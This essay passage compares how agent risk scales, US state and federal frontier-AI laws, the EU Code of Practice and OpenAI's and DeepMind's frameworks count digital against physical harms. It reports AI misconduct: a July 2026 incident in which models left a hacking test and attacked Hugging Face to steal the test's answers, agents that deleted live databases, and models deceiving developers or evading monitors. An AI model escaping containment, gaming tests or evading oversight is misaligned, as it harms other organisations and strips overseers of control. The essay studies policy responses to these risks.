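Kasirzadeh and Gabriel concede much of this. They call the scores pre-deployment heuristics and say that a proper assessment needs detail about the system and sector. They also say that the relative weights of the three environments may need adjusting, and that speed of action, scale of impact and reversibility could be added as dimensions. Efficacy is only one of the four properties they grade, so a chatbot with a modest efficacy score could still call for strict oversight because of its autonomy or generality.

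It would therefore be unfair to criticise the matrix as a finished rule, but changing its weights would not let it score an agent that fits none of its columns. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also conclude from the ranking that agents in contained environments may need only basic controls, while robots, autonomous vehicles and infrastructure controllers need comprehensive safety measures because they can cause material harm. They don't say what an agent that moves money would need.

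A more substantive reason to put physical environments at the top is that agents find them harder to work in. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) argues that digital agents owe much of their success to favourable conditions: they can read and write their interfaces directly, software can check the results, data are plentiful, and the environment is easy to copy and reset. Physical environments weaken all of these advantages, and they add time pressure and actions that can't be undone. This is a good reason to expect more mistakes from a robot and to test it more thoroughly before release.

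However, "cheap to copy and reset" describes a practice environment or a code repository with backups, not a live payment system. Stein reports that agents in real use have deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. A backup may restore a deleted database, but exposed patient records can't be made secret again. Irreversibility is at least as good a reason to separate practice environments from live ones as to separate digital environments from physical ones.

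### Adding a column

The obvious repair is a fourth column for direct digital action, in which an agent changes live software, records or accounts with no person in between. Someone then has to decide where it ranks. If it got the same scores as the mediated column, removing the person who approves each trade would add nothing to an agent's score unless its level of control also rose. It seems better to start by giving it the same scores as the physical column, because in both cases nobody has to agree before the action takes effect:

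| | Simulated | Mediated | Direct digital | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 | E.5 |
| Intermediate | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 | E.4 |
| Constrained | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 | E.3 |
| Observation only | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |

The trading agent now scores E.4, and an agent with nearly full control of a country's payment system could reach E.5. The financial adviser moves up a column when it starts to execute its own trades, just as the medical AI does when it starts to give treatment. The scale would still need a rule for agents that act in several ways, and the cautious rule is to use each agent's highest score.

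However, the new column would give an agent that can only rename files in one folder a score of E.3, the same as the warehouse robot and higher than ChatGPT-3.5. About two thirds of the tools in Stein's data are for software development and other computing work, so a regulator that required safeguards from E.3 upwards would cover many harmless coding assistants. Ranking direct digital action between mediated and physical action would reduce this problem, but it would need a finer scale and would bring back the assumption that physical actions are worse than digital ones such as emptying a bank account.

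The column also doesn't change the scores of the chatbot or the targeting aid. Both still score E.3 and can never pass E.4, because the matrix still lowers the score of any agent that works through people. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) sorts agents by whether they mainly change digital states, physical states or the state of a person. The categories can overlap, so a robot that helps someone take medication may belong to all three. They don't rank agents by risk, but a risk scale could borrow them. The voter would then count as what the chatbot changes, while the officer would still count as part of how the targeting aid causes harm. A scorer could judge the chatbot by how much it alters people's beliefs, without lowering its score for acting through them.

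### How other agent scales treat the environment

Most other scales and taxonomies from 2025 and 2026 do not rank physical environments highest. *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on a workshop of about 140 experts. It lists, without ranking them, seven types of tool with which a model may directly affect its environment. Physical extensions, such as robotic arms, are one type, and the others are running code, using a computer, logging in, connecting to other software, phoning people and dealing with other agents. A second NIST table sorts tools by whether they can change things or only read them, and by whether the environment is trusted. An agent with free use of a computer on the open internet falls in the cell with the fewest constraints, even though it acts only digitally.

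Stein built on the first of these lists and judged stakes separately, using a US survey in which workers report how their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation or finances. Finance stood out as a high-stakes field with unusually many action tools. Stein suggests that future monitoring will need finer categories and cites Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's as an example. But the payment tools whose growth Stein measured would not fit naturally into their matrix without another column.

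*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) grades agents by autonomy, separately from capability. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy. The scale therefore accounts for human review and distinguishes the officer's case from the voter's, but it does not measure how bad an unreviewed action would be.

*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) also grades how far a system interacts with its environment. It gives an intermediate to advanced grade to the characters of Smallville, a simulated town whose residents are language models, even though they live in a sandbox. Simple chatbots don't qualify as agents, partly because they typically lack "meaningful environmental impact". The scale may be fine for its purpose, which is deciding what to call an agent, but using it as a guide to risk would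 make the problem with persuasion worse, because it would rank a harmless simulation above a chatbot that talks to real people.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) does not rank environments. Anthropic had Claude rate 998,481 individual agent actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and averaged the ratings for groups of similar actions. Among the published examples, the digital task of planting hidden code that steals access keys scored highest for risk, at 6.0. Moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory came next, at 4.8, and showing patients' medical records scored 4.4. Autonomous cryptocurrency trading scored only 2.2, so digital actions don't always score high. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real and believes that many of the data thefts were tests, so these ratings are weak evidence of actual danger. They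 still show that a scorer can compare a chemical spill with a stolen key directly, without first deciding which environment matters more. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

A scale can rate robots as high-risk without scoring the environment they act in. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, scores those agents on properties such as autonomy, authority to act, reversibility and "blast radius", meaning how far the damage could spread. Physical agents such as surgical robots and autonomous vehicles score 3 on each of these four properties and are placed in the high-risk tier. They score this high because their mistakes can be irreversible and the damage can spread widely, and a digital agent with the same properties could get the same scores.

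## Which harms frontier AI laws count

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale is only advice, but a legal definition determines which risks a developer must manage and which incidents it must report. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the US think tank AEI, compares the frontier-model laws enacted by California, New York and Illinois. Under these states' definitions, a catastrophe can consist entirely of lost property, including intangible property such as money in an account. The first premise of the undercounting argument therefore looks weak under those definitions alone, but much stronger under the incident-reporting rules, where one broken wrist can matter more than the loss of $900 million.

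### What counts as a catastrophe in California

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that meets all of these conditions:

1. The developer's frontier model would materially contribute to the harm.
2. The harm would exceed the law's severity threshold, which is 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property losses.
3. It would arise from a single incident.
4. In that incident, the model would do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

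The second condition implicitly equates each death or serious injury with about $20 million of property damage, though the drafters probably just chose round numbers. Intangible property counts too, so the same figure applies to a deleted database as to a burnt factory. The law's definition of an AI model likewise covers outputs that influence "physical or virtual environments".

"Property" still leaves out a lot of non-physical harm. Nobody owns an election result or a working court, so damage to them does not count towards the billion-dollar threshold. Leaked medical records are a harder case, because the hospital still has its copy and may have lost no property. It is also doubtful whether lost income counts. If an airline's booking system fails for a week, the airline misses out on sales it would have made, much like the factory in *Spartan Steel* that could not carry out its last four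 melts.

Section 22757.16, in AGORA's copy of the law, explicitly excludes "loss of value of equity" from damage to or loss of property. If a cyberattack destroys $400 million of a company's data and its shares then fall by $5 billion, only the $400 million counts. The exclusion doesn't mention bonds or currencies, although it is unclear whether a fall in their price would count as "damage" anyway. Whether excluding share values makes economic sense depends on how much real loss a market crash causes.

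Under SB 53, whether a harm counts depends as much on the conduct that caused it as on the type of harm. The listed conduct includes "theft by false pretense", so an unsupervised chatbot that tricks people into handing over their savings meets the conduct requirement. Unlike the agent efficacy matrix, SB 53 doesn't give a harm less weight because it depends on a person's decision. But tricking people into changing their votes isn't on the list, so a chatbot that does this meets the requirement only if it has also escaped someone's control.

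SB 53 also makes it harder for a cyberattack to qualify as a catastrophe than for a weapon. A biological weapon can qualify if the model gives a human attacker expert-level help, but a cyberattack can qualify only if the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal gang directs a model step by step, the attack falls outside the definition even if it blows up a chemical plant and kills 60 people. This is the clearest way the definition undercounts digital means, even when the harm is physical.

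SB 53 doesn't define "single incident". Malware that spreads to a thousand companies overnight probably counts as one incident, but a thousand separate frauds over six months may not. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, was broader. It covered a "series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and it included attacks for which the model only gave precise instructions.

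### What developers must report

A developer's duty to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services depends on a second definition, of a "critical safety incident". It has four categories:

| Event | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss |
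| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but the event must show materially increased catastrophic risk |

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

The categories for weights and loss of control have no minimum number of injuries. They therefore give injury far more weight relative to financial loss than the law's definition of catastrophe supports. If a model escapes its developer's control and causes one person to break a wrist, the developer has to report it. If the model instead takes $900 million from bank accounts, the developer doesn't have to report it, because nobody is injured and the loss is below $1 billion.

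The reporting deadline also depends on whether an incident threatens physical harm. A developer normally has 15 days to report an incident, but must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an "imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". An imminent risk of losing every record in a state's benefits system would not shorten the deadline.

The whistleblower part of SB 53 has a wider version of the clause on stolen weights, which also counts damage to or loss of property. The wider definition helps determine which employees the law protects, namely those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, but it doesn't change what the developer must report. These employees must also have reasonable cause to believe that the information they disclose shows a violation of the law, or a "specific and substantial danger to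 the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk. A warning about a purely financial catastrophe might not meet the second test.

Officials can still learn about some digital dangers before an incident. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of frontier models, including risks that threaten only property. But these summaries describe possible harms, so they are a poor substitute for reports of actual incidents.

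### The Hugging Face breach

The injury condition leaves out incidents like one in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack. According to KQED, the company had told them to hack, but not to leave the test environment or break into another company's servers. The models did both, and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 700 AI agents joined the attack, an attempt to steal the answers to the test.

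At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. LawAI, a legal research institute, reviewed the law's four categories of reportable incident and concluded that three clearly did not apply. It found that the fourth, on deception, might apply, but that this was far from clear. One difficulty is that a model can break out of a test without deceiving anyone. The developer also has to show that the event demonstrated increased catastrophic risk, and the law doesn't specify how to measure that.

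The incident wasn't a catastrophe, which is a fair reason to keep it out of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. It is a weaker reason not to require a report, because a report takes little effort and is useful mainly as a warning. As LawAI argues, a government would want to know before mass harm happens. Developers must already report deception under SB 53 even if it harms nobody, and it is hard to see why a model that escapes and attacks another company should not count as a warning sign too.

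In this case the public found out anyway, because OpenAI and a group of outside investigators published the details. The next company may not disclose such an incident voluntarily.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, now considers the narrower law a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the breach (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, likewise concludes that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

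From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This requirement does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so the legislature would have to decide separately to change it.

### Why California narrowed the triggers

Legislators added the injury condition late, as a concession to the bill's opponents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September hearing, lists how they had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and added the exclusion for share values. They also limited some categories of critical safety incident to incidents that "actually result in harm".

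The enacted text is narrower than the committee's description. If criminals steal a model and use it to defraud thousands of people, the developer has no duty to report the theft under the clause on weights, even though it resulted in harm. The whistleblower version, which adds property loss, fits the description better. The mismatch may be a drafting accident, but the analysis doesn't discuss it.

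The analysis also gives no reason for preferring bodily harm to financial harm, and the objections on record are about other things. In a letter quoted in California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly floor, three business groups complained that the bill singled out large developers, endangered trade secrets and set excessive penalties. They also wanted the 15-day deadline to be more flexible, because a developer may not know all the facts by then. The groups were responding to the bill as amended in September, so the complaints that led to the injury condition may have been different.

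The best available explanation is therefore political bargaining. Legislators wanted fewer reports, and requiring an injury was a simple way to reduce the number. This makes the requirement weak evidence that California lawmakers considered non-physical harm less serious, though its effect is the same whatever their motive.

### New York and Illinois

New York's law was at first broader than California's but was later changed to follow it. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered "critical harm", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damages to "rights in money or property". The harm did not have to come from a single incident. It could result from a weapon of mass destruction, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime under the state's penal law if a person did it with intent,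 recklessness or gross negligence.

That version also required developers to report a wider range of incidents. They had to report the theft of model weights, or a model acting on its own initiative, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

The New York State Legislature's rewritten *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals that text and adopts California's definitions almost word for word. The threshold for deaths or serious injuries fell from 100 to just over 50 while the dollar threshold stayed at about $1 billion, so the implied value per death or serious injury rose from $10 million to $20 million. More importantly, New York adopted the single-incident condition, the exclusion for share values, and the injury condition for stolen weights and loss of control.

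New York sets a shorter reporting deadline than California. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining, or having enough facts to reasonably believe, that one has occurred. The reports go to an office in the Department of Financial Services. The department supervises banks and insurers, so it is presumably well placed to judge a large financial loss, but under this definition it may never receive a report of one below $1 billion.

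The engrossed text of Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also copies California's definition of catastrophe and its four categories of incident. It requires reports within 72 hours to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Its definition of property includes intangible property and makes no exception for share values. This alone doesn't show that Illinois counts share values, because California and New York also put their exclusions in a section separate from the definition.

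### The federal bill

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced H.R. 9925, a bill to set national rules for advanced AI, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), starts from California's definitions but changes them in two ways that matter for digital harm.

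The first change makes unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control reportable incidents even if nobody is hurt and no money is lost. OpenAI would very probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach within 72 hours, as a loss of control.

The bill also adds "cyber weapon" to the list of weapons. A model can therefore meet the conduct condition by giving a human attacker help that isn't publicly available, as it can with a biological weapon. This closes the gap for the gang that directs a model through an attack on a chemical plant, if the model helped to develop or release something that counts as a cyber weapon, a term the bill doesn't define.

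It doesn't define "loss of control" either, and without the injury condition, what must be reported depends much more on the meaning of that phrase. A coding agent that deletes a folder after its user tells it to stop has arguably escaped control. If every such event were reportable, officials would have too many reports to read. An injury requirement prevents this, but it excludes nearly all digital incidents. A better filter would be whether the model accessed systems without permission or kept acting after someone tried to shut it down.

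The bill keeps some of California's limits. Harm must come from a single incident, lost share value doesn't count, and the 24-hour deadline applies only when there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. But the bill's strongest power doesn't depend on physical harm. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, a cosponsor. An imminent loss of $1 billion in data could allow a suspension.

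These definitions would matter more than any one state's, because the bill would prevent states from imposing their own new duties on incident reporting, transparency and audits for catastrophic risk. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets.

The bill is not law. In late August, a House Democrat was pushing for a committee to take it up in September and add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

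### The European Union

The EU's rules set no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. The AI Act of 2024 defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the models' reach or from foreseeable harms, many of them non-physical, to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole".

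The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter must always assess four specified systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
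- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

Only the first risk is mainly about physical harm. The fourth has no counterpart in the American definitions. The list is a minimum, because developers must also look for other systemic risks.

For incidents, the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code turns this into deadlines and adds cybersecurity breaches:

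| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

The deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The developer must send an update at least every four weeks while the incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

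The EU probably puts a power cut ahead of a death because it is more urgent, not because it is worse. Other operators may still be able to protect themselves from a spreading attack, whereas an early report cannot undo a death. California's 24-hour rule is also meant for urgent cases, but it covers only physical danger. The comparison suggests that urgency alone does not justify putting bodily harm first.

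Article 73 of the AI Act sets separate deadlines for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Their providers have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of EU law, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. The article has no separate category for cybersecurity breaches.

The European approach avoids California's gap but is less precise. A developer can try to add up property losses under SB 53, but the Code requires it to judge whether a breach was "serious" and whether a disruption was "irreversible", and two careful lawyers could disagree. A cautious developer might report too much, while a less cautious one could argue that it need not report at all.

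### Four invented incidents

Four hypothetical incidents illustrate how the laws differ. Each involves a model and developer large enough for every law to apply, and nobody is injured in any of them.

| Incident | California, New York and Illinois | FRONTIER Act bill | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware destroys $2 billion of data | Reportable if the model acts unsupervised | Reportable, including with human direction if the model helps make a cyber weapon | Reportable |
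| Thieves use stolen weights for a $300 million fraud | Not reportable | Reportable | Reportable |
| A trading agent sets off a share-price crash | Not reportable | Reportable only if it is a loss of control | Probably not reportable |
| A year-long campaign sways an election | Not reportable | Not reportable | Reportable only if it breaches fundamental-rights obligations |

In a hypothetical ransomware attack, a model working without supervision breaks into thousands of companies in one night and permanently destroys $2 billion of data. In California, section 22757.11(c)(1)(B) covers the conduct as an unsupervised cyberattack, and subdivision (l) lets the intangible data count as property. If the risk was foreseeable, the developer has to report the attack as a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The same clauses apply in New York and Illinois.

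The attack might still fall below the threshold if the data themselves were worth $900 million and the other $1.1 billion was lost sales. If a gang directed each step, all three states would exclude the attack because of the human oversight, but the federal bill would probably cover it because the bill refers to cyber weapons. Under the EU Code, either version is a serious cybersecurity breach with a five-day reporting deadline, or two days if the attack irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure.

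If thieves copied a model's weights and used the model to trick pensioners out of $300 million, the three states' laws would not require the developer to report the theft. Their provisions on stolen weights apply only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury" (in California, section 22757.11(d)(1)). The fraud would not qualify as a catastrophic risk either, because the loss is too small and the thieves supervise the model. The developer would have to report the theft if it caused bodily injury to even one victim.

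Section 2(7)(A) of the federal bill makes the unauthorised access reportable before the thieves have defrauded anyone. The EU Code also covers the theft of the weights itself. An early report is especially useful here because banks could warn their customers while the thieves are still setting up.

Suppose an investment firm's agent sells shares so aggressively that others rush to sell, and the market loses $500 billion in an hour. California and New York exclude the fall in share values from the harm they count. Even without that exclusion, the crash would not be reportable, because a sale within the agent's instructions is not a cyberattack, theft or any of the other conduct the laws list. The crash would not be reportable in Illinois for the same reason, whatever its rule on share values.

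If the agent ignored the firm's trading limits, it would be evading its user's control, which could meet the conduct condition. Even then, the California and New York laws would not count the crash unless it also destroyed more than $1 billion of other property, because they exclude losses in share value. The federal bill would probably require a report in this case, because its loss-of-control trigger has no harm condition. The EU Code has no category that clearly fits a crash. The closest is serious harm to property, but it is doubtful that a brief fall in prices qualifies, and the disruption would not be irreversible if the exchange reopened the next day.

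Suppose a political group spends a year using a model to send personalised lies to millions of voters, and its candidate wins because of them. Every American text excludes this case on three grounds. Persuading voters is not among the conduct they list, a changed vote is neither an injury nor a loss of property, and a year of messages is hard to describe as a single incident. The developer also hasn't lost control of the model, since the group is using it as intended.

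In the EU, a developer that signed the Code should already have assessed the model for harmful manipulation. It is less clear whether the developer would have to report the campaign afterwards. The reporting ground that fits best is a breach of EU law obligations that protect fundamental rights, but someone would have to identify which obligation the campaign breached. The developer might also struggle to show that its model changed enough votes to matter.

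If the words "death or bodily injury" were deleted from the state laws, those laws would therefore cover the stolen weights and could cover a runaway trading agent. The election case would still fall outside the American laws, because their lists of conduct don't include it and they focus on property and single incidents.

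## Which harms AI companies' safety frameworks count

Most AI companies' safety frameworks cover hacking, and OpenAI's counts economic damage as severe harm even if nobody is hurt. In 2026, a model reached OpenAI's highest danger level for the first time, because of its skill at hacking. The frameworks therefore don't cover only physical effects, which weakens the first premise of the undercounting argument. They do have narrower gaps, since few companies set thresholds for manipulation, and the frameworks rarely mention fraud and almost never mention financial markets.

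### Severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the company's voluntary policy on the most serious risks. Version 2, from April 2025, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. "Economic damage" is a broader term than the "property" in California's SB 53, so an airline's lost bookings could count. OpenAI doesn't define the term, so it is unclear whether a fall in share prices that reverses within a day would count too.

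OpenAI tracks three categories of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold could make existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold could create a new kind of route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it.

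Only the biological and chemical category is mainly about physical harm. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, without human guidance, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems or, given only a general goal, devise and carry out a new kind of attack on protected targets. Neither condition requires physical damage or injury. The self-improvement category is even less directly about physical harm. One sign that a model has reached Critical there is that it produces a generation's worth of AI progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI worries that new risks would then appear faster than people could identify and manage them.

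In the biological category, a model can reach Critical, the top level, by running laboratory equipment and producing a biological threat from start to finish with no human help. It can also reach Critical without controlling any equipment, by advising an expert on developing a dangerous new pathogen.

OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons is even harder to reconcile with a bias towards physical harms, because the weapons' physical nature was part of its case for tracking them less closely. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear and radiological capabilities and made them a "research category", which it studies without setting thresholds. Its main reasons were that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so it cannot fully study the risk, and that anyone trying to build a bomb faces physical barriers, such as obtaining fissile material.

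### The first Critical model

OpenAI applied these thresholds to a model called Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, it wrote that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level. In tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the user's computer when the browser opened a file. It also found a way for an ordinary user of a hardened operating system to gain full control of the system.

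These tests measured whether Astra could break into software, and OpenAI did not need to show that a break-in would injure anyone. The rating still had large practical effects. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, limited who could use its most advanced hacking abilities, and began monitoring all use of the model with tools. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The rating was not the only cause of these changes, since some responded to the Hugging Face breach, in which Astra played no part. But a company that cared only about physical effects would be very unlikely to accept such delays, restrictions and extra computing. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

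OpenAI also wrote in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework because more capable models called for a broader approach. It described changes to monitoring, alignment and security, but did not mention persuasion or economic harm.

### The five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
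2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could reach the level of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those resources using the tools of about 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

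Four of these criteria closely match the Frontier Model Forum's four features of a risk that belongs in a company framework. OpenAI adds that the risk must be measurable. None of the five criteria mentions bodies or objects, so any disadvantage they create for non-physical harm is indirect.

Two hypothetical cases help show how. In one, a model changes enough votes to decide national elections, and in the other, trading agents set off a market crash. The entries below are judgements, and OpenAI has not published its own assessment of either case.

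| Criterion | Model that sways elections | Agents that crash a market |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable | Partly | Hardly |
| Severe | Only through later effects | Only if real losses are large |
| Net new | Possibly, because of lower cost | Doubtful |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Slow, but hard to undo | Yes |

Severity is the biggest obstacle for the election case. OpenAI's definition counts death and economic damage but not the loss of a fair election in itself. A stolen election would therefore count only if it led to one of those harms, for example because the winner started a war or wrecked the economy.

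The difficulty of measuring persuasion is a lesser obstacle to tracking it. Researchers can test how far a conversation with a model changes someone's opinion, but linking that change to an election result, let alone to severe harm, takes several uncertain steps. The categories OpenAI already tracks have a similar problem. In its *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found no clear mapping between OpenAI's thresholds and specific tests or numerical cut-offs. OpenAI tracks hacking and biology without such a mapping, so the lack of one for persuasion is a weak reason to leave it out.

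The market case fails for different reasons. Automated trading caused sudden crashes well before 2021, so a crash would probably not be net new unless AI agents made it much larger or harder to stop. More fundamentally, a crash depends on how many firms use similar agents, how much money the agents control, and how other traders react, rather than on a rare ability in any one model. A mediocre trading agent could contribute to a crash if thousands of copies sold at the same moment. OpenAI could therefore test each new model thoroughly before release and still learn little about this risk. Capability thresholds suit pathogens and hacking much better, because those attacks require expertise that few people have.

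### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

Persuasion was a tracked category in OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, but version 2 removed it. OpenAI said that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and that persuasion risks do not fit the criteria for inclusion. It did not specify which criterion they fail, but the same sentence refers to the definition of severe harm, so severity was probably at least part of the reason.

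In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would still deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. It also supports technical standards and state laws on labelling the origin of AI-generated content.

These measures may well do more against today's propaganda than a capability test would, because influence operations often rely on many fake accounts, which investigators can spot only once the operation is running. But none of the measures automatically becomes stricter as models get more persuasive. A ban on political campaigning would let OpenAI release a far more persuasive model under the same rules as the last one, while a tracked category would require it to test each major new model and hold back any that crossed a threshold without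 adequate safeguards.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticised the removal of persuasion. He accepts that society has to respond to many aspects of persuasion, but argues that no society-level response could cope with a model that met version 1's Critical threshold, which was the ability to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. He adds that the whole point of a preparedness framework is to track risks long before they become problems.

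The criticism is strong for a model that could talk nearly anyone into nearly anything, if one is possible, because media literacy and labels on AI-generated images would do little against it. The criticism is weaker for modest improvements in persuasion, which rival campaigns, journalists and sceptical friends can partly offset. How close current models are to either case has to be measured, and OpenAI would have more warning of the dangerous one if it kept testing for it.

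OpenAI's treatment of other capabilities also makes its removal of persuasion look inconsistent. OpenAI tracks self-improvement, which does no direct harm, because of what it might lead to. Persuasion could also lead to severe harm in several ways, such as by turning a company's staff against its security rules. OpenAI has research categories for capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the five criteria. Persuasion is not one of them, although the "long-range autonomy" category includes a model's ability to trick people when a cyberattack requires it.

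Arguably, OpenAI had a reasonable case in 2025 for not giving persuasion full thresholds, given how it defines severe harm, but a much weaker case for not making persuasion a research category.

### Manipulation in OpenAI's legal framework

In May 2026, OpenAI again listed harmful manipulation as a risk, in the *Frontier Governance Framework* it wrote to comply with California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. The Code requires developers to assess this risk. OpenAI's category includes influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. The new framework uses California's severity threshold, which is far below the one in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

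For cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, the company estimates how likely and severe the harm would be and sorts models into three tiers. The top two tiers for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons largely repeat the High and Critical thresholds. The tiers for loss of control range from models that deceive people only when heavily prompted to do so, to models that evade human control in ways that monitors cannot reliably detect.

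OpenAI's reasons for not setting tiers for harmful manipulation are only partly convincing. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, but it set three tiers for loss of control even though it calls most of them exploratory too. Its preference for monitoring after release makes more sense, at least for influence operations, because fake accounts are easier to spot when the model is in use than in a test. But OpenAI can monitor the model only while it runs it, so it could not see the output of a copy run from stolen weights.

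The missing tiers may also be a legal problem. Under the EU Code, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), developers should define measurable tiers for each systemic risk they identify, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI's public document is a summary, so the full version may contain tiers for manipulation.

### Google DeepMind's levels

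Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, from April 2026, sets critical capability levels for all three kinds of misuse it covers: weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For all three, if a model reaches one of these levels, the company must develop safeguards, test them, and argue in a written "safety case" that the remaining risk is acceptable before it releases the model to the public.

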